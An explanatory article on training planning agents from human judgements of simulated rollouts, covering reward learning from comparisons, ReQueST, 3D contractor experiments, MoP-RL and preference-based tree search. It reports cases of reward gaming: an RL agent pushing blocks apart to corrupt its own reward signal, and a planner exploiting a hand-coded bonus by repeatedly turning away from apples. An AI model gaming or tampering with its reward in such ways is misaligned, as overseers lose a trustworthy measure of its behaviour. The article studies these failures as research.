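# Human preference feedback on the simulated rollouts of planning agents

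## What is a simulated rollout, and where can human feedback enter?

Human preference feedback on simulated rollouts is a way of training planning agents in which people judge the futures an agent predicts as well as what it then does. A planning agent, such as a chess program or a robot's controller, predicts the results of several possible action sequences before it acts, and chooses by comparing them. Each prediction is a simulated rollout, a sequence of actions and predicted states that exists only as a computation. *Edge General Intelligence Through World Models and Agentic AI* (2025) describes this as counterfactual reasoning, in which the agent tries out an action inside a learned model "without actual physical execution".

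Outcome feedback, in which people judge only the final output or the executed behaviour, is more familiar. Chatbot developers call it reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error towards a higher numerical reward, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines RLHF as the variant that learns from human feedback instead of an engineered reward function. Judging the rollout instead is appealing for a machine that works near people, because a person can object to a predicted collision before it happens. But the prediction may be wrong, or the person may have no way to view it. It is also unclear whether disapproval of a predicted future rules a plan out or only leads the search to a different one.

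Take a warehouse robot that gains 10 for a delivery and loses 1 for every step. It has three routes to the shelf.

| Route | Steps | What happens on the way | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | brushes past a person | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| B | 8 | stays clear of everyone | 10 − 8 = 2 |
| C | 5 | brushes past the same person through another gap | 10 − 5 = 5 |

The reward has no term for people, so a planner that predicts all three routes correctly will pick A.

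### The parts of a planning agent

*TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) describes an agent for controlling simulated robots that has all the usual parts, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still counts it among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control. Its encoder turns an observation, such as a camera image, into a latent state, which is a list of numbers. The dynamics model takes a latent state and an action and returns the next latent state. Running it repeatedly along a list of actions produces a simulated rollout. (Much of the literature calls the dynamics model a "world model", and some authors use that name to include the encoder and the reward model too.) The reward model gives a number to each pair of state and action. In TD-MPC2 it learns to predict the rewards that the environment gives, so no human judgement goes into it.

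A rollout has to stop somewhere, because prediction errors compound with every step. The planner therefore simulates H steps and lets a value estimate, a learned guess at all the reward still to come, stand in for the rest. In the notation of Evers, Meo and colleagues (2026), in *EfficientTDMPC*, slightly simplified, the score of a rollout is

score = r(0) + γ·r(1) + … + γ^(H−1)·r(H−1) + γ^H·V(state H)

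where r is the predicted reward at each step, V is the value estimate and γ, usually a little below 1, discounts later rewards. Suppose the warehouse robot simulates only three steps and γ is exactly 1. Every route then collects −3 inside the rollout, and the value estimate does all the sorting: 9 for route A, which has one step and the delivery to come, 8 for route C and 5 for route B. This matters for feedback. A correction that reaches only the reward model leaves the old rewards in place for everything past the third step, until someone retrains the value estimate to match.

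The remaining part is the search procedure, which decides which action sequences to simulate and which one to choose. It favors high scores regardless of where they come from. Evers and colleagues point out that if the dynamics model or the value estimate is inaccurate, the planner can find action sequences whose estimated return is higher than what they would earn in the environment. This is usually called model exploitation.

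### One cycle of model predictive control

In model predictive control, an agent simulates many action sequences, executes the start of the best one, and then plans again. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced PlaNet, an unusually simple version with a dynamics model and a reward model but no value estimate and no policy (a function that maps a state directly to an action). At each time step, PlaNet does the following.

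1. The encoder estimates the current state from the camera images and actions so far.
2. The planner draws a batch of candidate action sequences from a proposal distribution. At the start of the cycle this is a bell curve for each future action, with mean zero and unit variance.
3. The dynamics model simulates one rollout for each candidate.
4. The reward model scores the predicted states, and the planner adds up the scores along each rollout.
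5. The planner keeps the best-scoring candidates, refits the proposal distribution to them, and goes back to step 2 for a fixed number of rounds. This is the cross-entropy method.
6. The agent executes the mean of the final distribution for the current time step only. It then takes a new observation and starts again from the wide bell curve.

Other planners differ in the details. *Neural Network Dynamics for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning* (2017) uses random shooting, which draws the candidates once at random and takes the best. TD-MPC2 updates the proposal distribution with a weighted average, starts from the previous solution shifted forward one step, and takes a fraction of its candidates from a learned policy. *SkyJEPA* (2026) applies a sampling planner of the same family to quadrotor drones. All of these planners replan at each step because, as *Deep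 Online Learning via Meta-Learning* (2018) explains, fresh state information keeps the errors of an imperfect model from accumulating.

Hafner and colleagues describe a planner that evaluates thousands of action sequences at every time step. No person can review that many, so feedback has to train some learned part of the agent, which then applies it to rollouts that nobody sees. Even when a rater approves a rollout, the agent may not carry it out in full, because it executes only the first action of a plan and then plans again.

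Model predictive control, as described above, scores each candidate sequence separately, whereas tree search grows a branching structure of possible actions from the current state and returns to the branches that look promising. The best-known example with a learned dynamics model is MuZero, introduced by Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. The search uses predictions of reward, value and likely next actions at each node, and the agent then picks its real action in proportion to how often the search visited it. MuZero ran 800 simulations per search in board games and 50 in Atari games, far fewer than PlaNet's thousands. Its internal states are trained only to predict reward, value and policy accurately and need not correspond to anything in the game, which makes them difficult to show to a person.

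Agents in the Dreamer line use simulated rollouts at an earlier stage, to train a policy inside a dynamics model. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) first train a dynamics model on recorded video of the game Minecraft, then add a policy and a reward model, and finally improve the policy by reinforcement learning on simulated rollouts that start from recorded scenes. Their agent, Dreamer 4, obtained diamonds, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, without any practice in the game itself. After training, the policy acts without comparing possible futures, so Dreamer 4 is a planning agent only in a loose sense. Feedback on its rollouts would have to shape the policy during training, because the agent has no candidate plans to score or reject when it acts.

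### Learning a reward from comparisons

According to Kaufmann and colleagues, two groups independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011. Nearly all later work builds on the version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which runs three processes in parallel. A policy acts in an environment and learns to maximise the output of a reward model. The system sends a rater pairs of 1- to 2-second clips from recordings of the policy's behaviour. The reward model trains on the rater's answers. The rater can prefer either clip, call them equal, or decline to compare them, in which case the system drops the pair from the data.

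A comparison carries no number, so the method needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Write R(A) for the sum of the reward model's outputs over segment A. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons in the 1950s, gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring option has a 73% chance if the gap is 1, 88% if it is 2 and 98% if it is 4. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. Because only the difference matters, adding 100 to both scores changes none of the predictions. Comparisons therefore can't determine the reward's zero point, and the experimenters had to set it by normalising the outputs.

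Fitting the reward model means minimising the cross-entropy loss, summed over all queries:

loss = −[ μ·log P(A preferred to B) + (1 − μ)·log P(B preferred to A) ]

Here μ is 1 if the rater chose A, 0 if the rater chose B, and 0.5 for a tie. If the reward model gives A an 88% chance, the loss is 0.13 when the rater chooses A and 2.12 when the rater chooses B. If many people answer the same query, the loss is lowest when the predicted share choosing A equals the actual share, so the percentage of raters who choose A determines the difference between the two scores.

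Real raters also make mistakes, which the formula alone handles badly because it predicts almost perfect agreement whenever the gap is large. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. They also trained several reward models and sent raters the pairs on which those models disagreed most, though in some tasks this did worse than picking pairs at random.

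The experiments covered eight simulated robotics tasks, with 700 queries to a human rater on each, and seven Atari games, with 5,500 on each. Contractors gave most of the robotics labels, and one of the researchers gave them on two tasks. Each task took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. The team also tested simulated raters, programs that always preferred the segment with the higher true reward. On the robotics tasks, training with 700 labels nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. Human labels there were between half as efficient and just as efficient as simulated ones, except on one task where they did better, apparently because the instructions asked for a robot that stood upright. The curves for human raters on these tasks come from single runs, so the exact ratios are unreliable.

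Every segment in these experiments came from executed behaviour. The robots were simulated, but the physics simulator was the environment in which the policy acted. The agents had no dynamics model of their own and did no planning. A rater who disliked a clip was therefore objecting to something that had already happened. With a physical robot and a person in the aisle, the objection would come after the robot had made contact with the person.

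Relying on executed behaviour also limits the situations that the reward model is trained on. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their labels at the beginning of training, the policy later reached situations that the labels did not cover. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced extremely long rallies. They addressed this by continuing to collect labels as the behaviour changed. A planning agent runs into the same problem sooner, because it scores thousands of predicted states that it may never visit. Later methods, starting with ReQueST, show raters segments from simulated rollouts instead.

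### Four places where feedback on rollouts can act

People's judgments of rollouts can change the reward model that scores the rollouts, the proposal distribution that generates the candidates, the dynamics model that predicts the states, or a filter that discards some rollouts.

Human feedback can enter through the reward model, where the Bradley-Terry model applies unchanged. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) had real users compare clips of a racing car generated by a learned dynamics model rather than the actual game. They fitted a reward model to the users' answers and then used it for model predictive control. This kind of feedback adds a finite penalty or bonus to the total reward, so other benefits can outweigh it.

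Feedback on the proposal distribution acts before scoring, and the planner cannot select a sequence it never draws. TD-MPC2 already has a learned policy that supplies some of its candidates and could be trained on such feedback, but Hansen and colleagues train it on value estimates, without human judgement. If people's preferences shaped that policy, the warehouse planner might draw few routes that pass close to a person. It could still draw one by chance, and if that route scored well under an unchanged reward model, the refitting in step 5 of the cycle would shift later candidates towards it.

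For feedback on the dynamics model, *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) uses a different question, which is which of two rollouts is more physically realistic. It replaces R in the Bradley-Terry formula with the log-likelihood of the segment under the dynamics model, so the loss trains the model to give realistic transitions a higher probability. In the paper's maze example, one rollout reaches the goal in 3 steps by clipping through a wall, and another takes 7 steps around it. A rater asked which is better at the task may choose the 3-step rollout and so reinforce the error. The labels in the experiments came from a program that knew the true transitions, so the paper doesn't test how reliably people would answer the realism question.

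A filter is a constraint that removes a rollout from consideration whatever its score, whereas the reward model only penalises it. The closest established practice is safe reinforcement learning. *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models* (Liang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) summarises this as a field in which researchers set explicit limits on behaviour and enforce them with tools such as safety shields. Human labels could train a filter too. Kazantzidis and colleagues collect suitable labels by asking users whether each clip is safe before asking which one they prefer. However, they convert the answers into stronger training labels for the reward model, so an unsafe rollout loses points but remains a candidate.

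### The warehouse robot with a learned penalty

Suppose raters watch simulated rollouts of routes A and B side by side, and 88% of them prefer B. Turning the Bradley-Terry formula around gives the gap in score that would produce this share:

R(B) − R(A) = ln(0.88 / 0.12) ≈ 2

The task reward alone puts A ahead by 4, and under the formula a lead of that size would have only about 2% of raters choosing B. Something has to come off route A. Keep B at its task total of 2, since comparisons cannot fix the zero point, and assume that one point of task reward counts the same as one point in the formula. If p is the penalty on A, then

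2 − (6 − p) = 2, so p = 6

and the learned score of route A is 6 − 6 = 0. The figure depends on how much error one allows the raters. With the 10% chance of a random answer that Christiano and colleagues assumed, the same 88% would imply a gap of about 2.5 and a penalty of about 6.5. The plain formula gives the rounder number: a penalty of 6 on route A.

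## How does an agent learn a reward from behaviour it has only imagined?

The penalty of 6 on route A came from one well-chosen query. By comparing routes A and B, the raters showed how much they mind a robot brushing past someone, which they could not have shown by comparing two empty aisles. Since nobody can watch every rollout, most research on learning from rollouts is about which ones to show raters.

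Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, asked people to compare pairs of driving manoeuvres that an algorithm had composed from scratch, subject to the car's equations of motion. The researchers supplied those equations, so the algorithm did not have to learn them. They chose comparisons because people find it hard to put a number on a manoeuvre. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, contrasts rating a manoeuvre's safety from 1 to 10 with saying which of two is safer.

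The algorithm keeps a probability distribution over the reward functions that the rater might have, and picks the pair of trajectories for which the rater's answer should rule out the largest share of them. In the warehouse, suppose that the penalty p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12, and that the rater never errs. Route A is worth 6 − p and route B is worth 2, so the rater will prefer B if p is above 4. Preferring B rules out a third of the range and preferring A rules out two thirds, so the expected share is 2/3 × 1/3 + 1/3 × 2/3, or about 0.44. Now replace B with a pointless ten-step detour, worth 10 − 10 = 0. The rater will prefer the detour if p is above 6, so either answer rules out half the range. A robot pursuing reward would never take that detour, so a system that shows people only executed behaviour would be unlikely to include this more informative comparison.

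Sadigh and colleagues proved a bound on how many queries their method needs. They showed that in simulated driving, their method found the intended reward faster than methods that chose their queries passively or didn't synthesise them, and then ran a user study.

### ReQueST, step by step

Most environments don't come with equations for their dynamics. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) start with an agent that doesn't know the dynamics, the reward, or which states are unsafe. They call their method ReQueST, for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization".

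1. Random policies act in the training environment, with no rater involved. The recordings are off-policy data, meaning that they come from some other behaviour than that of the agent under training. The system fits a dynamics model and a model of starting states to them. If states are images, it also fits an encoder and a decoder, which turns latent states back into pictures that a rater can view.
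2. The system searches for a rollout that would be worth labelling. It does this four times, with four different objectives.
3. The rater labels every transition in those rollouts as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. The system retrains the reward model on all the labels so far and returns to step 2, until the rater is satisfied with what the queries reveal about the reward model.
5. A planner uses the finished reward model for model predictive control.

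The labels in step 3 are scalar labels, because each of the three categories stands for a fixed number. The reward model is a classifier, or more exactly the average of four classifiers, and its score for a transition is

score = P(good)·R(good) + P(neutral)·R(neutral) + P(unsafe)·R(unsafe)

In the navigation experiment, the constants for good, neutral and unsafe were 1, 0 and −10, so a transition with a 90% chance of being neutral and a 10% chance of being unsafe scores −1. In the driving game they were 10, 0 and −1. The experimenters picked these numbers, so the rater had no say in how many good steps make up for an unsafe one. Comparisons do measure that trade-off, as the 88% in the warehouse did. In both experiments, "unsafe" was also a penalty rather than a constraint.

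The search in step 2 adjusts a rollout τ by gradient ascent to maximise

J(τ) + λ·log p(τ)

where p(τ) is the probability of the rollout according to the models from step 1: the probability of its starting state multiplied by the probability of each transition that follows. J is one of the four objectives.

| Objective J | Reason to ask | What it produced in the driving game |
|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain: the four classifiers disagree most | The label is likely to change the reward model | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
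| Highest predicted reward | Some of these rollouts will be bad ones that the reward model overrates | The car drives down the road and takes a turn |
| Lowest predicted reward | Unsafe states are rare in ordinary data | The car leaves the road as fast as it can |
| Most novel: furthest from anything already labelled | Early estimates of uncertainty are unreliable | The car stays still, since it was moving in most of the earlier data |

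The constant λ sets how realistic a query has to be. At λ = 0, the search can string together states that no sequence of actions would connect. At λ = ∞, each state must be the one that the dynamics model predicts from the state before it, and only these queries are simulated rollouts in the strict sense. A low value lets the search reach situations that the training environment never offers, but the rater may not be able to make sense of them. Reddy and colleagues found that λ = ∞ worked best in the driving game. Even high finite values gave incomprehensible clips, and they ended up taking the first frame of each query from a real recording. An intermediate value worked best on a test with handwritten digits, where the reward model had to cope with digits absent from the training environment.

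### Why search for high predicted reward?

If the reward model overrates a state, the planner will tend to head for it, but a random sample of rollouts may never include it. With its second objective, ReQueST runs much the same search before deployment and shows the resulting rollouts to a rater, who can correct the reward model's errors before the planner acts on them.

The navigation experiment shows this. An agent moves around a square that has a goal region towards the lower left and a trap towards the upper right. The reward model started from a few demonstrations, with neutral states near the lower left corner and good states a little further up and to the right, inside the goal. It extrapolated from these and predicted even higher reward further up and to the right. The first queries chosen for high predicted reward were therefore in the upper right corner, well past the goal. The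 rater labelled them neutral, and after a few more rounds the same objective produced queries inside the goal.

The check works only if the rater recognises the overrated behaviour as bad and the search finds the errors that the planner would find later. An error in the dynamics model can also hide a bad outcome from both the rater and the search. It is also unclear how much the objective of high predicted reward contributed to the results. When Reddy and colleagues removed the objectives one at a time, dropping this one did no harm in navigation, where only uncertainty mattered. In the driving game, removing the objective of low predicted reward did the most harm, because it supplied most of the examples of unsafe driving.

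### Results with simulated raters

All the labels in these experiments came from a program that looked up the true reward. Each result covers three random seeds.

In the navigation task, the agent started in the lower left corner, next to the goal, during training, and in the upper right corner, close to the trap, during testing. Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two baselines that gathered labels only by acting in the training environment. One followed the current reward model, as in the work of Christiano and colleagues, and the other acted at random. ReQueST's reward model detected 100% of unsafe states, and its agent never entered the trap. The baselines detected none, and their agents had a failure rate of 75% and never completed the task.

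These figures are less impressive than they look, because the researchers designed the test so that the baselines would rarely come across the trap. When they tested the reward models in the training environment, ReQueST did no better than the baselines and sometimes did worse. They also wrote the navigation dynamics by hand rather than using a learned model. Each query was a single jump from the starting corner to any point in the square, with λ at 0. The agent could move at most a hundredth of the square's width per step, so most of those jumps were impossible for it, and the simulated rater was in effect labelling points on a map. The experiment supports asking about places the agent hasn't been, but it provides little evidence on whether rollouts from a learned model are good enough to judge.

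Car Racing, a video game seen from above, is the better test. Its dynamics model learned from images, and each query was a 50-step rollout. A transition counted as good if the car reached a new patch of road, unsafe if it left the road, and neutral if it was on a patch it had already visited. Training and test used the same starting conditions. ReQueST still beat both baselines, whose queries were repetitive and seldom included a car on the grass. It also clearly beat a version that drew random rollouts from the same dynamics model, so part of the gain came from the search. The ReQueST agent drove faster than the cautious demonstrations that the reward model started from.

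An agent that acts at random to learn the dynamics may do what the method is meant to prevent. Reddy and colleagues reply that a single dynamics model can serve many later tasks, so the random exploration need not be repeated for each one, and that recordings of safe experts could replace it. DeepMind's *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (2019), a blog post on the same work, acknowledges that the method had succeeded only in simulated domains with fairly simple dynamics, and proposes 3D environments as a next step.

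### Human contractors in a 3D environment

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) took that step in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, using paid contractors instead of both the random exploration and the simulated raters. Their agent sees a small arena in first person, at 96 by 72 pixels. Two apples lie in the open and a third is behind a gate, which opens when the agent steps on a button. The agent eats an apple by getting close to it. An episode lasts at most 900 steps.

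The experimenters built two dangerous versions of the arena, each in three sizes. In the cliff-edge version, there are no walls and the agent can fall off. In the dangerous-blocks version, the environment transmits rewards through the distance between two red blocks, so an agent that bumps into them tampers with its own reward signal and corrupts it. Touching a block counts as unsafe.

The contractors' work divided up as follows.

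| Task | People | Time | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore the arena without entering unsafe states, to train the dynamics model | 20 | 160 person-hours | 15,000 recordings, about 10 million frames |
| Judge rollouts of random actions | 1 | 8 person-hours | 500 sketches |
| Judge rollouts optimised for high or low predicted reward | 1 | 2 person-hours | 200 sketches |

About 94% of the human time went into teaching the agent how the environment works, and judging rollouts took the other 6%. More judging would not have helped much, because the agent's performance levelled off at roughly 250 sketches.

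A reward sketch is a curve that the contractor draws with the mouse while watching a 50-frame segment. The curve's height at each frame is the reward for that frame, so these are scalar labels again, though finer than ReQueST's three categories. The researchers' instructions fixed most of the values in advance. Contractors were to draw zero when no apple was in view, raise the curve as the agent approached one, and drop it to the minimum as soon as the agent came near an edge or a block. Because the contractors were following these instructions, the experiment doesn't show what they themselves would have preferred. It also can't show how much raters differ, because only one person sketched in each round.

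Rahtz and colleagues kept only two of ReQueST's four objectives, high and low predicted reward. Their planner simulates 128 random action sequences of 100 steps each, executes the first 50 actions of the best one, and replans. This is slow enough that, even with 50 machines, the agent took about 15 minutes to play an episode that takes a person about 15 seconds.

The team compared this agent with R2D2, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent with no dynamics model. R2D2 had the advantage of the true reward, +1 for each apple and −1 for a fall. Larger penalties of −5 and −10 stopped it from converging. In the cliff-edge arena, R2D2 learned to eat all three apples, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned to stay on the platform. The ReQueST agent ate about two of the three apples, and its training involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events, all of them caused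 by contractors who mistakenly walked off the edge while recording. An agent that moved at random ate about one apple and fell in roughly half of its episodes.

Some of the recordings included falls, which the dynamics model might have needed in order to predict a fall. The researchers tested this by deleting every recording that contained an unsafe state, training a new dynamics model on the rest, and collecting new sketches of its rollouts. The resulting agents were about as safe as before in both kinds of arena, probably because contractors followed the instructions and marked down the approach to the edge. This gave the planner reason to turn back before reaching any state missing from the dynamics model's training data. Training without unsafe recordings would not work where danger comes suddenly. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone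 floor, where the cup is safe until the grip opens.

In the dangerous-blocks arena, R2D2 barely learned the task. It pushed the blocks as far apart as it could, which fixed its reward at a high value until the end of the episode. The ReQueST planner gets its scores from the reward model, not the blocks, so it had nothing to gain by moving them. It was the only agent that could do the task, although it touched blocks more often than it fell off the cliff, especially in the smaller arenas where they were hard to avoid. This protection depends on a person recognising tampering in a video. Two red blocks are easy to see, but the researchers acknowledge that future systems may tamper in ways people can't recognise.

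The agent did much worse when contractors labelled clips good, neutral or unsafe instead of drawing sketches, and it barely managed to eat one apple. Only about 10 of the 500 random rollouts showed the agent eating an apple, so the reward model had very few examples of success. A sketch also gives credit for getting closer to an apple, so the model can learn from nearly every clip with an apple in view.

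### A bonus that no rater checked

With sketches of distance, reward rises as the agent nears an apple and falls to zero once the apple is gone, so the best plan is to walk up to the apple and stand there. Rahtz and colleagues dealt with this by coding the planner to add a bonus of 100 whenever the predicted reward reached 0.7 and then dropped to 0.1 or less within 15 steps, on the assumption that the agent had just eaten the apple.

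The agent found another way to produce the same pattern. It walked up to an apple and turned sharply away, so that the apple left its field of view and the predicted reward collapsed, then turned back and did it again. The search for high predicted reward is supposed to expose such behaviour before deployment, but it was unlikely to do so here because it followed the gradient of the reward model, and the bonus was a separate rule with no gradient. The contractors were therefore judging rollouts optimised for a different score from the one the planner later maximised. ReQueST's advance check covers only the reward that its query search maximises.

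The claim of near-zero accidents needs another qualification, because the team chose the reward model's settings by running agents in the actual arena and seeing which did best. They did this because the reward model's error on held-out sketches was a poor guide to how the agent would behave. They concede that nobody could do this with a real robot, where each trial of a bad setting risks an accident. They had wanted to test the agent inside the dynamics model instead, but the model's predictions did not stay coherent or accurate enough over a whole episode. The experiment shows that people can judge rollouts of a 3D scene well enough to train a fairly competent agent, but it leaves open how to tell whether the agent is ready.

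### MoP-RL compares rollouts the planner already has

Sadigh et al. collected preferences. Reddy et al. and Rahtz et al. collected scalar labels for single transitions or frames, though ReQueST could in principle also use comparisons. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (Liu, Datta et al., 2023) returned to preferences and kept the learned dynamics model. In its method, MoP-RL (model-based preference-based reinforcement learning), the rater picks the better of two whole rollouts, which is less work than labelling every state in each. The reward model then learns from these choices through the Bradley-Terry formula.

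MoP-RL draws its queries from rollouts its planner already generates, instead of running a separate search. Like PlaNet, it plans with the cross-entropy method, which refines its candidates over several rounds. Once per episode, at a random time step, MoP-RL keeps a few rollouts from every round. The early ones are varied and mostly poor. The last round's rollouts score highest under the current reward model, so they serve the same purpose as ReQueST's second objective with no extra computation. They would not be enough on their own, because they resemble one another and a person would struggle to choose between them.

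From this pool the system picks the pairs with the highest information gain. It trains several reward models, each of which gives a probability that the rater will prefer the first rollout, and computes

gain = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

where H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an answer is, equal to 1 bit for an even chance and 0 for a certainty. Suppose there are four reward models. For one pair of rollouts, two models give 95% and two give 5%. The average is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while each model alone has an entropy of about 0.29, so the gain is about 0.71 bits. For another pair all four models give 50%. The average has an entropy of 1 bit here too, but so does each model, and the gain is zero. The rater's answer to the second query would be close to a coin toss, and no model would learn from it. ReQueST's measure of uncertainty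 is algebraically the same quantity, applied to the label of a transition instead of the answer to a comparison.

MoP-RL also differs from ReQueST in when the agent acts. ReQueST finishes the reward model before the agent acts on it, whereas MoP-RL alternates between acting for an episode and asking more questions. This weakens the safety argument, because the agent executes plans in the environment while the reward model is only partly trained.

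MoP-RL can also pretrain the reward model using a handful of imperfect demonstrations. It trains a policy to copy them, runs that policy inside the dynamics model with different amounts of random noise, and assumes that rollouts with less noise are better. This produces ranked pairs without a rater or any action in the environment.

Liu and colleagues compared MoP-RL with PEBBLE, a leading preference-based method with no dynamics model, and gave both the same number of queries. The first column of rollouts below covers exploration before any reward learning, which MoP-RL uses to collect data for its dynamics model.

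| Task | Queries | Method | Exploratory rollouts | Rollouts during reward learning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, from coordinates | 60 | PEBBLE | 150 | 200 | 100% success |
| | | MoP-RL | 1,000 | 30 | 100% success |
| Maze, from images | 1,000 | PEBBLE | 5,000 | 3,300 | 0% success |
| | | MoP-RL | 2,000 | 800 | 25% success |
| | | MoP-RL with 10 demonstrations | 2,000 | 800 | 68.8% success |
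| Robot arm scratching an itch | 80 | PEBBLE | 150 | 100 | average reward −46.1 |
| | | MoP-RL | 2,500 | 8 | average reward −26.9 |

With two demonstrations, MoP-RL solved the coordinate maze after only 18 rollouts of reward learning. It also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, though that experiment did not include a comparison to PEBBLE.

The paper's main claim is that MoP-RL needs far fewer interactions with the environment. This is true in the image maze, but in the other two tasks it is true only if the data for the dynamics model is left out. With that data included, MoP-RL needs 1,030 rollouts to PEBBLE's 350 in the coordinate maze, and 2,508 to PEBBLE's 250 for the robot arm. Liu and colleagues argue, as Reddy and colleagues did, that one dynamics model can serve many users with different preferences. Based on the coordinate maze figures, MoP-RL would need fewer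 rollouts in total from the sixth user onwards, even if PEBBLE reused its own exploratory rollouts. The method therefore suits a robot maker with thousands of customers, but not a one-off task.

A program gave all the preferences. It made no mistakes, and it skipped any pair whose true rewards were too close, to mimic the difficulty people have with such pairs. Liu and colleagues list the lack of a user study as a limitation. Kazantzidis and colleagues later had real people compare rollouts from a learned dynamics model. They also tested ReQueST against a method that learns from preferences and the reasons behind them.

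## Can preferences guide the search itself?

In the methods described so far, people's answers train a reward model, which scores rollouts that the planner has already simulated. The search procedure determines whether the score also influences which rollouts the planner simulates next. Suppose the penalty of 6 applies to every route that brushes past a person. Route A is then worth 0, route C −1, and route B still 2.

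### One penalty in four planners

A random-shooting planner draws all its candidates at once. Suppose it draws 100, of which 50 follow route A, 40 follow C and 10 follow B. It simulates all 100 regardless of the reward model, and the penalty only changes the final choice from A to B. If no candidate had followed B, the planner would still have chosen A, because it doesn't draw more candidates when scores are low.

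The cross-entropy method, which PlaNet and MoP-RL use, refits its proposal distribution to the best candidates. Suppose it keeps the best ten of the same 100. Under the task reward alone, all ten follow route A, so the next round consists mostly of variations on A. With the penalty, the best ten are the ones that follow B, and the search moves there. The preference score then affects what the planner simulates, but only from the second round on, and only if the first round included a good route. In PlaNet, the effect also disappears at the next time step, when the planner goes back to its wide bell curve.

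In tree search, the score affects every visit after the first few. A common rule, called UCT, sends each new simulation down the branch with the highest value of

average score of the branch + 2C·√(2·ln n / n(a))

where n counts the visits to the current node, n(a) counts the visits to the branch, and C sets how much the search explores. The square root is large for branches that the search has rarely tried. Take only routes A and B, divide their scores by 10 to keep them between 0 and 1, and set C to 1/√2. Under the task reward, route A gets about 77 of the first 100 visits. With the penalty it gets about 35. The search now spends most of its effort on B, though it still simulates the contact with the person dozens of times.

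A planner with a trained proposal distribution can take preferences into account before it simulates anything. If training on raters' answers makes the planner propose a route past a person only once in 1,000 tries, about nine in ten batches of 100 candidates will contain no such route. But if the training wrongly discourages a good route, even an accurate reward model can't correct the mistake, because the planner rarely gives it that route to score.

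### Tree search that uses comparisons directly

All four planners need a number for each rollout, so someone has to turn the raters' comparisons into scores first. Joppen, Wirth and Fürnkranz (2018) removed that step in *Preference-Based Monte Carlo Tree Search*. They argue that badly chosen values can misdirect a search.

Each iteration of ordinary Monte Carlo tree search follows one path down the tree, adds a node at the end, plays random actions from there, and uses the resulting reward to update the average at each node on the path. An algorithm that only accepts comparisons can't use this single result, because there is no other result to compare it with.

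The preference-based version therefore follows two actions at every node. Call them the champion and the challenger. Each node keeps a table of wins, in which w(i,j) is the number of times action i has beaten action j there. From this it computes an optimistic estimate of how often i beats j:

u(i,j) = w(i,j) / (w(i,j) + w(j,i)) + √(α·ln t / (w(i,j) + w(j,i)))

Here t is the number of comparisons so far and α controls exploration. One iteration then goes as follows.

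1. The algorithm picks a champion from the actions whose estimate is at least 0.5 against every other action. If the previous champion still qualifies, it has a 50% chance of staying.
2. The challenger is the action with the highest estimate against the champion.
3. The algorithm follows both actions. Where an action leads to a node already in the tree, it repeats steps 1 and 2 there. Otherwise it adds a node and plays random actions up to a depth limit.
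4. It compares the two results and records a win in the node's table, or half a win each for a tie.
5. It passes the preferred result up to the parent node, which compares it with the result of the parent's other action.

The whole iteration resembles a knockout tournament, with the final at the root. The square root in the formula keeps the algorithm from dismissing an action too early. With α at 0.5, an action that has lost 7 of its 10 comparisons, at a node with 100 comparisons in total, has an estimate of 0.30 + 0.48 = 0.78 and could still become champion. If it has lost 70 of 100, at a node with 1,000 in total, the estimate is 0.30 + 0.19 = 0.49 and it drops out. Once a node has a clear winner, the champion and the challenger can be the same action. The algorithm then runs one rollout and skips the comparison.

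Joppen and colleagues pass only one result up the tree because passing both would double the number of comparisons at each level. With that doubling, a single noisy iteration could outweigh everything previously recorded at the root. In preliminary tests, passing up the preferred result worked much better than the alternatives, including a random choice.

Joppen and colleagues tested the method on the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides eight numbered tiles around a 3 × 3 grid to reach a target arrangement. The preferences came from a program's estimates of how many moves each position was from the solution, rather than from people. An ordinary tree search used these estimates as numbers, while the preference-based search used only which of two positions had the better estimate. Both searches used the actual rules of the puzzle, so there were no prediction errors.

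With up to about 1,000 simulated moves per decision, both methods lost most games, and the ordinary search did somewhat better. Above that, the preference-based search usually had a slightly higher win rate. These win rates are for the best of 40 settings for each method, with 100 games per setting, so a small lead could be luck. There is stronger evidence that the preference-based search was less sensitive to its settings. Its win rate hardly fell between the best setting and one at the 80th percentile, while the ordinary search's win rate fell considerably more. With poor settings and a large budget, however, the preference-based search improved more slowly. The experiment suggests that a search can work without numerical rewards in a small puzzle, at least when the comparisons are consistent.

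### The cost of comparing, and ordinal tree search

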